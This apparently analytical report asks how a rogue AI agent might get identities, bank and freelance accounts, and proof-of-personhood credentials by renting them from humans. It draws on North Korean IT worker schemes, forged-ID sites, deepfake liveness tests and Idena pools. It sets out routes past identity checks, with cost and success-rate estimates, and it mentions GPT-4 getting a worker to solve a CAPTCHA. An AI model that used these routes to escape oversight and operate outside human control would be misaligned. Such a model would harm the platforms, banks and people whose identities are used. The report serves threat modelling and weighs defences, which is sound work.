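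Didenko paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers, even though freelance work should need fewer such helpers than a salaried job. A client who wants a script or a translation usually has no reason to send a laptop. One likely reason for the hosting is that an account with an American name looks suspicious if every login comes from abroad. An AI agent's IP address would raise the same suspicion if it ran on a rented server.

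### Which checks exposed the workers

Document checks did not stop these schemes from running for years. A background check on a stolen identity can come back clean because it examines a real person's record. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some of the Wangs' associates allegedly used background-check firms to choose whom to impersonate. A researcher quoted in the article says staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for such workers and claim to have checked them. An employer that relies on the agency inherits its mistake, much as a developer site inherits the weakness of the laxest email provider it accepts.

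The FBI still recommends stricter checks at hiring, including a US passport, several forms of identification, live verification and E-Verify, the government system for confirming that a new employee may work in the country. It says only that these checks "can raise friction". It also warns that no single sign reliably identifies these workers, and that lists of known names can block honest applicants and hurt the people whose identities were stolen.

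Companies hired the workers, but WYSU (2025) reports that the workers tried and failed to get jobs at two federal agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service. The Justice Department's account gives no reason for the failure. In-person checks are one possible reason, and in January 2025 the FBI advised companies to do as much of their hiring in person as they could. By October 2026, however, the workers were getting around in-person checks by paying Americans to give fingerprints and take drug tests for them.

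Monitoring after hiring can reveal more because it covers the worker's daily activity. The FBI describes signs such as remote-control software on a company laptop, downloads unrelated to the job and bank details that change unusually often. It recommends that employers combine many weak signs and keep checking identity throughout employment. This takes more resources than a single check at hiring, and the FBI acknowledges that aggressive versions could harm legitimate employees, since honest remote workers show many of the same signs.

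An agent would show only some of these signs. Most of the North Korean workers have to record their screens so that their superiors can track their work, and as a result they almost always take company data with them. Some also steal or sabotage. KnowBe4, a security company, unknowingly hired a worker who began loading malware as soon as the company laptop arrived. An agent working only for wages would have no supervisor to satisfy and no reason to install malware, so its employer would have less to notice.

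The workers changed how they operate, which is the clearest evidence that checks have some effect. The FBI attributes their growing use of paid helpers partly to better detection by companies. Stricter checks seem to have pushed them from forging identities towards renting them, which involves more people who want payment and might expose the scheme. But the Wangs' scheme ran for more than three years before anyone stopped it, and the one in the Ohio indictment ran for about six.

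### What a freelance platform can check

Didenko's customers paid him for accounts on platforms that let people open an account for free and bid for contracts. The platforms must have asked for something his customers could not supply, or else an American name attracted better work.

A platform can ask for documents at sign-up, call the freelancer on video, and require that the name on the payout account match the name on the profile. A stolen identity might pass the document check but fail the video call. The payout check should catch someone who holds only the freelance account, because the money would have to go to an account in the victim's name. Didenko met that need too, selling accounts with American money transmitters as well as with job platforms, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme*. His 2,500 accounts come to about three per identity, which would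 fit customers who wanted a set of accounts in one name.

Someone who willingly lends out their account can pass all three checks, because even the wages go to their own bank account. The platform can then rely only on what it observes afterwards, such as logins from unexpected places or an account delivering more work than one person could.

Platforms and banks do close accounts on such grounds. The FBI lists account bans among the reasons the workers go through bank accounts, addresses and social media profiles so quickly. It is unclear how long a rented account lasts or what share of bans results from any particular check. In Didenko's case, the Justice Department shut down his business by seizing his website in May 2024, the same month Polish police arrested him. According to CyberScoop, his whole scheme lasted six years.

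### Without a state, savings or friends

A rogue agent would lack the organisation that North Korea provides. The state trains its workers and puts them into teams. Its network also extends to the US, where Kejia Wang supervised at least five other Americans after travelling to China in 2023 to meet his contacts. Lacking the state's backing would matter less financially, because the state takes an estimated 85–90% of what its workers earn, while an agent could spend whatever was left after computing costs on helpers. The state also shelters its workers from arrest, so the US government often can only impose sanctions. *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that it sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians in October 2026. An agent can't be arrested either, but a hosting company can switch off its server.

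Needing money up front is a real obstacle if the agent has to buy an identity from someone like Didenko. It is a smaller obstacle if the helper works for a share of the wages, as in the Ohio indictment, because the agent would then only have to pay for its own computing until the first wages came in.

Most of North Korea's American helpers were not loyal accomplices, so the third apparent difference is smaller than it seems. The workers advertise fake freelance jobs, invent reasons why they need someone in the United States, and look for people short of money. Before Chapman's sentencing, Fortune reported that she claimed to have helped unwittingly, although she had pleaded guilty. The customers were not loyal to their suppliers either. According to the Justice Department, one client disliked the service at Didenko's laptop farm in Virginia and had him send the laptop to Chapman instead.

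Like an agent, the workers can't sue a helper who keeps the wages. Suppose that each payment is worth the same amount and the helper keeps a share $s$ of it. A helper who pockets a whole payment gains an extra $1-s$ of it once, but loses $s$ on each of the $n$ payments that would have followed. Honesty pays better only if

$$n > \frac{1-s}{s}$$

The six helpers in the Wang case received about 14% of the revenue. At that share, a helper would need to expect at least seven more payments to stay honest. Chapman charged about 1%, and at that rate a helper would need to expect nearly a hundred. At 50%, two would be enough, and an agent that gave away half its wages would still keep a larger share than a North Korean worker does. The calculation treats all future payments as certain, which overstates the incentive to stay honest. A platform that bans accounts quickly interrupts the work and also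 makes helpers less trustworthy, because it lowers $n$, the number of future payments they can expect.

Some helpers also keep cooperating out of fear. Greig quotes an FBI warning that the workers have hired people to go to the homes of laptop-farm operators and intimidate them. An AI agent without money or contacts would find such visits much harder to arrange.

North Korean IT workers already have some of an AI agent's main expected advantage, the ability to work many accounts at once. They use chatbots to write messages and keep up several jobs, and they hand whole jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary, so labour did not limit how many jobs they could hold. An agent could copy itself easily, but at Chapman's ratio of companies to identities, it would still need about 220 identities for a thousand jobs.

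### Are helpers scarce?

The supply of people willing to do one small task seems large. GPT-4 persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA in the 2023 test. Dozens of North Korean teams are hiring Americans and others, and the homes in Texas suggest that one state can provide many hosts. The trade also extends beyond the United States. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes how Argentina opened an investigation into a woman who allegedly laundered the workers' earnings, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. Some workers also recruit and train "collaborators" themselves, according to Security Alliance.

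Lending a name for months is a bigger favour than solving a puzzle, and the prison terms in the table should deter some people. The charges were mostly wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, none of which depends on the worker being North Korean. A helper who deceived employers for an agent could face the same charges. A helper who let an agent do honest work through an account in their own name might be breaking only the platform's rules, so the deterrent would be much weaker.

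A marketplace where AI agents could hire people directly would make recruiting easier, but the number of people registered there would be a poor measure of the supply, because registering takes almost no money or effort. Better measures would be the number of tasks people had completed and been paid for, and how many of those involved lending a name or a bank account. Didenko's business shows how much the two kinds of count can differ. He had up to 871 identities and more than 2,500 accounts, and prosecutors connected them to jobs at 40 companies. The count of 40 may leave out small freelance clients, and some of the identities may have been spares to use when a platform banned others.

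## Identity checks at banks and payment companies

Freelance wages end up at a bank or a payment company, where the checks are stricter than on most of the sites described so far. Anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to identify its customers, so it can't drop a check that annoys them, as an email provider can. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have faced such a check.

### Opening an account from a phone

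Customers who open an account remotely usually photograph an identity document and take a selfie or record a short video. The bank compares their details with other records and with lists of sanctioned people, and monitors transactions once the account is open.

| Step | Legal duty it serves | What an application with no human behind it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Document image | Identifying the customer and keeping a record | A convincing picture of a document, generated or stolen |
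| Selfie with a liveness test | Verifying that the applicant is the person on the document | Video of a matching face that responds to instructions |
| Database match | Verifying the details against an independent source | The details of a real person |
| Sanctions screening | Refusing to deal with listed people and companies | Any name that is not on a list |
| Monitoring | Noticing and reporting suspicious transactions | Ordinary-looking payments for as long as the account is open |

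The selfie step combines two tests, which *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) sets out formally. Let $x$ be the photo on the document, $V$ the selfie video and $v$ a still from it. Face verification $F$ compares the two pictures, and liveness detection $L$ decides whether the video shows a live person. The bank accepts the applicant as the document's owner if

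$$F(x, v) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad L(V) = 1$$

Neither test checks whether the document is real. An agent with a stolen document has to imitate the owner, but an agent that invented the document chose the face in $x$ and only has to produce video that matches it.

The database match, by contrast, catches invented people but not stolen identities. The Bloomberg reporter Jennah Haque found that somebody had submitted 13 college applications in her name, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI turns identity theft into an industrial-scale operation*. Her name, date of birth, address and social security number were correct, and the only visible error was a high school she had never attended.

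Sanctions screening adds almost no protection against a rogue AI agent, because it checks only the name a customer gives. The North Korean workers whom the United States has sanctioned would pass it under their borrowed American names.

Banks and payment companies monitor an account for as long as it is open, but they look for signs of crime. An agent doing honest freelance work would receive modest payments from a platform and pay a hosting bill, as many human programmers do. Signs that software is operating the account are also becoming less useful, since some customers now let their own agents use their bank accounts.

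Under the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, whose main provisions apply from 10 July 2027, banks may let an AI system decide whether to accept a customer, but only with "meaningful human intervention". Customers may ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it. This protects honest people from a faulty algorithm, but the explanation could also give a forger some idea of why the forgery failed.

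### OnlyFake

OnlyFake was a website that generated pictures of identity documents for $15 each. Its creator, Yuriy Nazarenko, had previously edited passport scans by hand, and a good one could take him up to a week, according to Cox (2026) in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. He first automated the work with templates and later added generative AI. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, revealed the site in early 2024. When 404 Media tested it, the site produced convincing documents within minutes, as Thubron recounts in *US arrests OnlyFake operator*.

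The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reports in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* that OnlyFake customers could order fake driver's licenses from all 50 American states and fake passports from the United States and about 56 other countries. Customers could make the documents look like scans or snapshots of a card on a table. They paid in cryptocurrency and could buy up to 1,000 documents at once.

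An agent with no legal identity could therefore have bought documents from the site, though Tenner's $4.75 would not have been enough for one. Cox reports that North Korean IT workers used the site.

Prosecutors counted at least 10,000 documents, but the true number may be far higher. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the site's proceeds, which at $15 each would be 80,000 documents. The prosecutors said the pictures let customers get around identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, but they gave no success rate.

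Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026 after Romania extradited him. He faced up to 15 years in prison, but in June the judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. By then OnlyFake had inspired copycats. The FBI has shut down some of its competitors, so forgers face some risk, but customers who lose one supplier may find another.

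An OnlyFake picture could satisfy only the document step. Some companies require only that step, and they are the most exposed. A bank that also required a selfie and compared the details with independent records would have caught many of OnlyFake's customers, unless they had ordered a document in a real person's name and could imitate that person on video.

### How often fakes get through

The largest independent test of these checks is the Remote Identity Validation Rally, run by the US Department of Homeland Security. In one phase, the department tested seven document-checking systems on genuine licenses from Maryland and California and on fakes that its investigators helped supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents.

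Products did better at matching a selfie to a document. Ten of 16 met the department's minimum standard in a phase with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

The department also tested 18 liveness products against "presentation attacks", in which the attacker shows the camera a photo, a mask or some other substitute for a live face. Active products require the applicant to do something, while passive ones do not. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive products and three of the six active ones met the minimum for stopping attacks.

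| Test | Fakes accepted | Genuine applicants or documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Document checker, best result (the vendor's own account) | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Document checker with the fewest wrong rejections | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document checker with the most wrong rejections | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| Passive liveness, best result | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Active liveness, strictest result | 0% | About 6% |
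| Injected face swaps, Brno University of Technology | 2.8% | 11.1% |

The 0.88% figure comes from Microblink, which sells the product and cites the department's results. The worst document checker rejected nearly all honest applicants and still accepted more than one in ten fakes, so a high rejection rate does not necessarily make a product hard to fool.

The liveness results are weak evidence of how well these checks would stop a rogue agent, because an agent on a rented server has no face or mask to hold up to a camera and would have to inject a video instead. The international standard for testing presentation attacks does not cover injection, so a product can do very well on such a test and still be vulnerable to injection. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), the European standard for identity proofing by "trust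 services", such as companies that issue electronic signatures, now requires independent tests of injection detection.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested injection in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. Six volunteers at Brno took part in 108 video sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36 of them, and in the other 72 one of two freely available programs replaced their face with somebody else's. The researchers' system prompted volunteers to perform random actions, such as turning their head or covering an eye. It accepted two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions.

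The random actions made fakes much easier to detect. The detector rated a randomly chosen fake session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one 87.8% of the time when the volunteers held still, and 98.8% of the time when they had to move. But one program's fakes were harder to detect when the person put a hand in front of their face than when they held still, possibly because its makers had designed it to handle such obstructions. A bank would therefore have to keep testing the actions it asks for against new faking software.

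The 2.8% is only a rough guide because the experiment used six people and two programs. The attacker also had a person in front of the camera, whose movements the software copied. A rogue agent working alone would need software that animated a face directly from the bank's instructions, which Firc and colleagues didn't test. Otherwise it would have to find someone to sit in front of the camera, much as GPT-4 found a worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

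A fake applicant has to pass the document check and the selfie check in the same application. If a share $q_d$ of fakes passes the document check and a share $q_s$ passes the selfie check, and the two are independent, the average number of applications per success is

$$N = \frac{1}{q_d\, q_s}$$

With the Brno result for $q_s$, this gives about 260 applications for a document checker that accepts 13.8% of fakes and about 4,100 for one that accepts 0.88%. Hundreds of applications would look suspicious, at least if they went to the same bank. The estimate assumes that attempts are independent, but a picture that fools a document checker once will probably fool it again. An agent that found a weak combination could therefore need far fewer attempts.

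Evidence from real banks is thinner. In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) issued an alert about deepfakes. It had seen a substantial increase since 2023 in suspicious activity reports that mentioned them, and criminals had used generated documents to open accounts and move money through them. The Paypers reports that banks mostly detected these documents when they rechecked account-opening paperwork, so those fakes had passed the checks at sign-up. Fakes that no bank has detected don't appear in the reports.

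FinCEN listed nine warning signs of deepfake use. They include a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, a refusal to use multifactor authentication, and a photo that appears in an online gallery of generated faces, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024). An agent could avoid a gallery match by generating a new face.

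Figures from companies that sell fraud protection are more dramatic and need more caution. According to Business Standard, the security company Check Point claims that trained experts correctly identify AI-generated faces only 41% of the time, and the public about 30%. If that is right, the human reviewer whom European law will require should focus on inconsistencies in the application rather than on the face. The credit bureau TransUnion puts global fraud losses at more than $534 billion a year but doesn't say how much of this involves AI.

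### Money mules

A money mule receives money in their own bank account for somebody else and passes it on. Some mules know what they are doing, and others believe they have found a job processing payments. A rogue agent could use a mule's bank account much as it could use an account rented from a freelancer.

A mule who lends an agent a genuine identity passes every step of the account-opening process. The mule may even have opened the account years before meeting the agent. Better deepfake detection would not help, because nothing in the application is fake.

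The remaining obstacles are the bank's monitoring and the mule's reasons to refuse or cheat. If the agent leaves its wages in the account, the mule has a growing sum to steal. If the agent moves the money out as soon as it arrives, the account begins to resemble the mule accounts that banks look for. An agent with small, regular earnings might manage by keeping a small balance and spending mainly on hosting, but it could not save much.

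Chapman's long prison sentence is a poor guide to what such a mule would risk, because she also ran a laptop farm and used stolen identities. A mule who handled an agent's legal earnings would be harder to charge with money laundering, since the money would not come from a crime. The mule might still have deceived the bank about whose money it was, and the bank could close the account for that alone.

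Buying an account that has already passed an identity check avoids the need for a lasting relationship with a mule. Check Point says sellers on Telegram offer such bank and cryptocurrency accounts. This is again a vendor's claim, though DomainTools found similar offers.

### Wallets without an identity check

A self-held cryptocurrency wallet, like Tenner's, is a pair of cryptographic keys that the owner generates, so no company can demand a selfie first.

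From July 2027, the European regulation will bar banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency services from keeping anonymous accounts for their customers, or accounts that help to disguise transactions, including through coins designed for anonymity. Holders of existing anonymous accounts will have to pass an identity check before using them again. The ban applies to companies that hold accounts for others, so it does not cover wallets whose owners keep the keys themselves. *EU Regulation prevention of money laundering*, a summary on the Privacy Guides forum, also lists self-held wallets as still allowed.

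The identity check therefore comes when the owner spends or exchanges the cryptocurrency. An agent that wants ordinary money has to sell its coins through an exchange, and a regulated exchange will ask who it is. An agent that only wants to keep running can skip the exchange by paying a hosting company directly in cryptocurrency. A hosting company is not a bank, so the ban on anonymous accounts doesn't oblige it to identify its customers.

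As with the email providers, an agent that has cryptocurrency needs only one hosting company that accepts it without asking for documents. European rules restrict another option, anonymous prepaid cards. Companies that process card payments for European merchants may not accept such cards from outside the EU unless the Commission has allowed it on the basis of a proven low risk.

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet still has to earn the coins. Most freelance clients pay through platforms that send money to bank accounts or payment companies, so a wallet helps an agent most if its customers already use cryptocurrency.

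### Payout delays and reserves

Payment companies often delay payouts to new customers, and some hold back part of the money for longer as a reserve against refunds. Both measures work even if the company doesn't know who the customer is, because it already has the money.

Suppose an agent earns $e$ a day and spends $b$ a day on computing. The company pays out after $D$ days but keeps a share $r$ of each payment for another $T$ days. To survive until the company starts to release the reserve, the agent needs savings of

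$$S = Db + T \max\bigl(0,\; b - (1-r)e\bigr)$$

In an invented example, an agent earns $25 a day and spends $20. If the payment company pays out after two days and holds no reserve, the agent needs $40 to keep running until the first payout. If the company instead pays out after 14 days and holds back 25% of earnings for a further 90 days, the agent needs about $393, even though its work is profitable. By the time the first reserved money is due, the company holds about $913 of the agent's earnings. If it then asks for a new selfie and the agent can't provide one, the agent may never receive that money.

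A delay also gives the bank or payment company time to review the documents again, which is how banks mostly found the AI-generated ones in FinCEN's reports. A second review on day ten is much more useful if no money has left the account by then.

A 90-day reserve would hurt honest newcomers much as it hurts the agent. A freelancer with no savings, for example, may need the first payment for rent.

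### Stored documents and the Discord breach

Critics of identity checks object that every company that collects passport pictures gives thieves a target, and that stolen pictures enable the fraud the checks are meant to prevent. In autumn 2025, an attacker seeking to extort money broke into 5CA, which handled customer support for the messaging platform Discord and used photos of government IDs to review appeals about users' ages. Discord estimated in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the breach might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

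The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million such photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. That would be about 29 photos for each of the 70,000 users in Discord's estimate, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The hackers, who wanted a ransom, had reason to exaggerate, and Discord had reason to keep its estimate low.

A photo of a genuine ID is more useful to a forger than an OnlyFake picture. The details belong to a real person, so they can pass the database match as well as the document check. The photo also shows the person's face, and *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* cites research in which a single photograph was enough to animate a face and fool commercial liveness tests. The objection is therefore right about the danger, but it is a weaker argument for dropping the checks, because without them an agent would not need a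 stolen document at all.

The longer the company keeps the pictures, the more a breach exposes. Fortune (2026) reports that in a later test with another vendor, Discord said the information could be stored for up to seven days. European banks will have to keep copies of customers' documents for five years after they turn an applicant away or a customer leaves. A company that checked 1,000 people a day (an invented figure) would hold documents for 7,000 people under a seven-day limit and for more than 1.8 million under a five-year one.

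The regulation lets banks keep a reference to the information instead of a copy, provided that they can immediately give the authorities the original and that nobody can alter it. This leaves fewer copies to steal, though somebody still has to store the original. The EU's planned identity wallets could further reduce the need for pictures by letting customers prove who they are with a signed digital credential.

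## Proof of personhood: World ID and Idena

Proof of personhood is evidence, such as a signed credential, that an account belongs to a distinct human. It does not reveal which one. Its supporters want websites to accept it where a passport check would be excessive. A rogue agent could not get such a credential honestly, so it would have to get one from a person.

### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. An issuer must give each person at most one, and must regularly renew or recheck it so that stolen and sold credentials lose their value. Holders must be able to use it at many services without anyone being able to link their visits, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

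The issuer could be a government, a company or a nonprofit. To limit each person to one credential, it can rely on an existing document, measure a part of the body such as the iris, or ask people it already trusts to vouch for newcomers. Vouching works poorly on its own because someone with separate circles of friends could get a credential through each circle.

The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break modern cryptography. Enrolment therefore has to depend on something physical, though people don't necessarily have to meet the issuer. A passport could be enough, because its holder had to go through an in-person process to get it. But an issuer that accepted a photo of the passport, instead of reading the signed data on its chip, would have the same weakness as the banks' document checks.

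A service has to recognise a returning holder without learning who it is. Small numbers show how this can work. Suppose Ana's phone picks the secret key 6. The issuer has published the number 11, and the phone raises 11 to the power of 6, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder:

$$11^6 \bmod 23 = 9$$

The 9 is Ana's public key.

1. The issuer checks that Ana is a person it has not enrolled before and adds the 9 to its list of valid keys. It never sees the 6.
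2. Ana signs up at a freelance platform, whose own published number is 5. Her phone repeats the calculation with 5 in place of 11 and sends the platform the result, $5^6 \bmod 23 = 8$.
3. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the platform that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the same secret key produced both the 8 and some public key on the issuer's list. The platform doesn't learn which public key it was.
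4. If Ana tries to open a second account there, her phone can only produce 8 again, so the platform refuses.
5. At a hosting company whose number is 7, her code is $7^6 \bmod 23 = 4$. If the two companies compare records, they find an 8 and a 4 and can't tell that both came from Ana.

Anyone could find Ana's key by trying every possibility if the divisor were as small as 23, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. The issuer can't work out her codes either, because that takes the secret key. Adler and colleagues call the service-specific code a nullifier. The nullifier protects only the use of the credential, so the two companies might still recognise Ana by her browser or email address.

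### World ID

World ID is the largest proof-of-personhood system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project behind it, World, which launched as Worldcoin in 2023. Applicants look into a device called the Orb, which photographs the eye with infrared cameras and depth sensors and turns the image into a code (Thubron, *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users*). World compares the code with a global database and issues a World ID if the person has not registered before.

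World's goal is a billion scans. By its third anniversary in July 2026, it had verified more than 18 million people with Orbs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3*. World also claims 39 million users, which presumably includes people who have its app but were never scanned.

Regulators have slowed World ID down. Kenya banned the project a month after it launched. Thubron lists bans, suspensions or serious orders in Spain, Hong Kong, Portugal, Indonesia, Brazil and the German state of Bavaria, mostly over privacy. Adler and colleagues note that some governments later lifted their restrictions.

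World ID already works with Tinder, Zoom, DocuSign, Okta and Vercel, which hosts web applications. Tinder gives verified users a badge but doesn't require verification to join. As long as World ID stays optional, a rogue agent can skip it and go without the badge.

### Sales of World IDs

Like an ordinary login, a personhood credential doesn't prove who is using it. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) cites reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered World credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. It also cites an allegation, from an article by critics of the World project, that a World ID cost $30 at one point. A single price from 2023 is a poor guide to today's market.

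World has proposed two remedies. The first would let people return to an Orb, cancel their old World ID and get a new one. This would make buying an ID risky, because the seller could take the money and then cancel it. World had not introduced this option by December 2023, but called it a priority for 2024. The second would have the user's phone compare the user's face with the one the Orb recorded. World concedes in its white paper that neither the phone's software nor its camera image can be fully trusted, which is the same injection problem that banks have with selfies.

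Zoom uses a stricter face check called Deep Face. According to Forsal.pl's *World ID cyfrowy dowód na potwierdzenie, że po drugiej stronie jest człowiek*, it compares the signed picture from the Orb, a new scan from the user's device and a frame of the video that other participants see. Someone who had bought a World ID would have to imitate the seller's face live, but someone who rented one could ask the lender to join the call. The check also doesn't protect email or hosting accounts, which involve no video call.

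Enrolment may become easier to abuse. In Poland, staff verify each applicant's identity before the scan, but Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that World's developer, Tools for Humanity, plans to adapt the Orb for self-service. An unattended Orb would have no staff to notice a recruiter bringing in one person after another.

### Idena's pools

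Idena, a much smaller system, discouraged account sales, so operators paid people for their time instead. The blockchain network launched in August 2019 and paid each verified human in its own cryptocurrency. Every one to three weeks, all participants took a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles by recognising which order of pictures told a story. Simultaneous testing is one of Douceur's conditions for telling identities apart, and it worked fairly well. Anecdotal reports suggest that a few quick people kept two accounts and, very rarely, three. Bots failed to create fake accounts up to May 2022, though today's models might do better.

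Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroyed the account. The seller still knew the key, so they could withdraw the stake right after the sale. The buyer also needed a human to take the next test.

Operators therefore hired people to take the tests and kept control of the accounts. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take the tests for pay in local currency. Some used modified software that hid the account's key from them. An Indonesian operator later built up more than 1,400 accounts within a year. A video from an Egyptian pool showed children.

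In March 2021 Idena let accounts join openly declared pools, which made pools easier to study. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. They searched the blockchain for accounts that acted at the same moment or in quick succession, and for earnings that flowed to the operator and did not return. All 31 showed signs that somebody other than the participants held the accounts' keys. The researchers counted pools that sent each other money as one operation, which left 23 operators.

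In May 2022, those 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts, or roughly 6,000, and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest had 19% of the accounts. The table shows the whole network at that time. The rewards and votes in the middle row are calculated from the other two rows.

| Accounts on 7 May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
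| In small pools, often families | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2% |

The 40% figure could be too low, because it excludes 84 pools with between 15 and 100 accounts, which held another 21.5% of the network. Blockchain records also don't show what participants had agreed to. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that most were "puppets" partly because they found no complaints and no advertisements for services that hold people's keys, but a pool whose members understood the arrangement could leave the same record. Consent matters little to the question of rogue agents, though, because the operator controlled the accounts either way. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman own its tokens.

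The researchers could not observe how much money participants received. An account earned between $1.60 and $98 per round, with a median of $14, for 15 to 30 minutes of work. The study estimates median wages at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator who paid the local median wage could keep most of the earnings.

Warnings placed in the tests had little effect on the pools. Voting was more effective because each pool had only one vote, so people outside the pools could change how Idena paid rewards. Two of the three largest operations shut down after these changes. Such a change would affect a rogue agent less, because it would want the accounts for work elsewhere.

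### What a lender would charge

The main argument for a cap is that it changes the price of an account from cents to whatever a person charges to lend their credential. A vendor of SMS codes can buy more SIM cards, but the supply of credentials is limited by the number of people. If a service allows one account per credential, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts there needs 10,000 lenders.

That number is large for a recruiter, but it is only about 0.056% of the 18 million verified holders who could lend their World IDs, or one in 1,800. Seven operators the size of the Indonesian one would nearly be enough, and they could recruit people who had never been scanned.

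Idena gives a rough idea of the rent. At the local wages above, paying a participant for half an hour per round would cost $0.36 in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia. With a round every one to three weeks, that comes to about $6 to $57 a year per participant, or $60,000 to $570,000 a year for 10,000 accounts. The same number of ten-cent SMS codes for X or Instagram would cost $1,000. The cap would make spamming unprofitable for many spammers if their accounts earn only a few cents each.

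The cost would be small for a rogue agent that needs only one account of each kind. Tenner's $4.75 would have paid an Indonesian participant for 13 Idena rounds, if Tenner had found one and no operator had taken a cut. People lending their World ID might ask for more, since they would have to consider what the agent might do with it.

Two features of the design also reduce the number of lenders an agent needs:

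- Ana's codes at the freelance platform and the hosting company look unrelated, so she could lend her credential at both. One lender could supply an agent's email, hosting, freelance and payment accounts, much as one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms.
- Adler and colleagues want several issuers, and each could give the same person a credential. If a service accepted five issuers and allowed one account for each credential, 10,000 accounts would need only 2,000 lenders.

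The accounts might even pay for their own expansion. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, describes on bford.info an attacker who doubles the number of fake identities in each round, using their income to pay the people who keep them verified. Suppose that finding a lender costs $c$, that an account earns $y$ a month after computing costs, and that the lender asks for $r$ a month. The account has then paid for the next lender after

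$$T = \frac{c}{y - r}$$

months. The agent in the earlier payout example cleared $5 a day, or about $150 a month. If finding a lender cost $30 and the rent was $5 a month, each account would pay for another in about six days, plus whatever delay the platform puts on payouts. Growth stops when the rent reaches $150 a month, or when the agent runs out of customers.

### Raising the rent

Frequent rechecks are the most direct way to raise the rent, because the lender has to be available for each one. But to bring the rent to $1,800 a year for someone who accepts $2.18 an hour, the checks would have to take more than two hours a day, and honest holders would give up long before that. Rechecks do turn a one-off sale into a continuing arrangement, which gives the lender more chances to back out.

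Letting people cancel and replace a credential has a similar effect, although a lender who is paid regularly has a reason not to cancel. Adler and colleagues warn that replacement must not be too easy. If a new credential produces new codes that a service can't connect to the old ones, a holder banned from that service could rejoin as a new user.

A ban is a serious penalty for someone who earns a living on the platform, but it does not affect a lender who never planned to use the platform. Extending the ban to other services would break the rule that nobody can link a person's visits. A deposit avoids this problem because the lender would lose money. Idena's stake was a kind of deposit, but the pool operators held the keys and collected the stakes themselves. A deposit large enough to deter lenders would also exclude honest people who could not afford it.

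The threat of prison should deter some of the people who help North Korean workers, but it would be weaker for people who rent out their proof-of-personhood credentials. A platform that catches an agent using a rented credential can ban the credential, but can't tell the police whose it was, because the system keeps holders' identities private.

Adler and colleagues expect that services wanting to keep AI out will have to look for signs of it, such as round-the-clock activity. They also predict that services that don't limit the number of accounts per credential will attract "authentication farms", in which people use their credentials to open accounts and then hand the accounts to AI. A limit makes such farms hire more people, as Idena's pools did.

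### Agents that act for a verified human

In March 2026 World introduced AgentKit, which lets AI agents act on behalf of verified humans. Adler and colleagues had proposed a similar system, in which an agent would show that a real person was behind it and a service could suspend that person's credential if the agent caused harm. The service could also see when many agents belonged to the same person, without learning who that person was. An honest agent, as Tenner claimed to be, could then distinguish itself from an anonymous bot.

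A rogue agent with a rented credential would look the same to the service. The proof shows that a human once agreed to let an agent use the credential, but not that the human knows what the agent is doing or could stop it. It also doesn't identify anyone a victim could sue. Adler and colleagues accept that some services will need to know the agent's specific principal, which will probably require a fuller system for verifying agents.

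### Irises, exclusion and power

Privacy groups object that nobody can replace an iris after a leak. World replies that the Orb doesn't keep the raw images unless the user consents, and that the iris code isn't connected to the key that controls a user's money. World has also published the Orb's design, but this doesn't prove that a particular Orb follows it. Checking newcomers for duplicates also requires World to keep something derived from every earlier scan. Adler and colleagues reply more broadly that personhood credentials don't need biometrics, since an issuer could rely on government documents.

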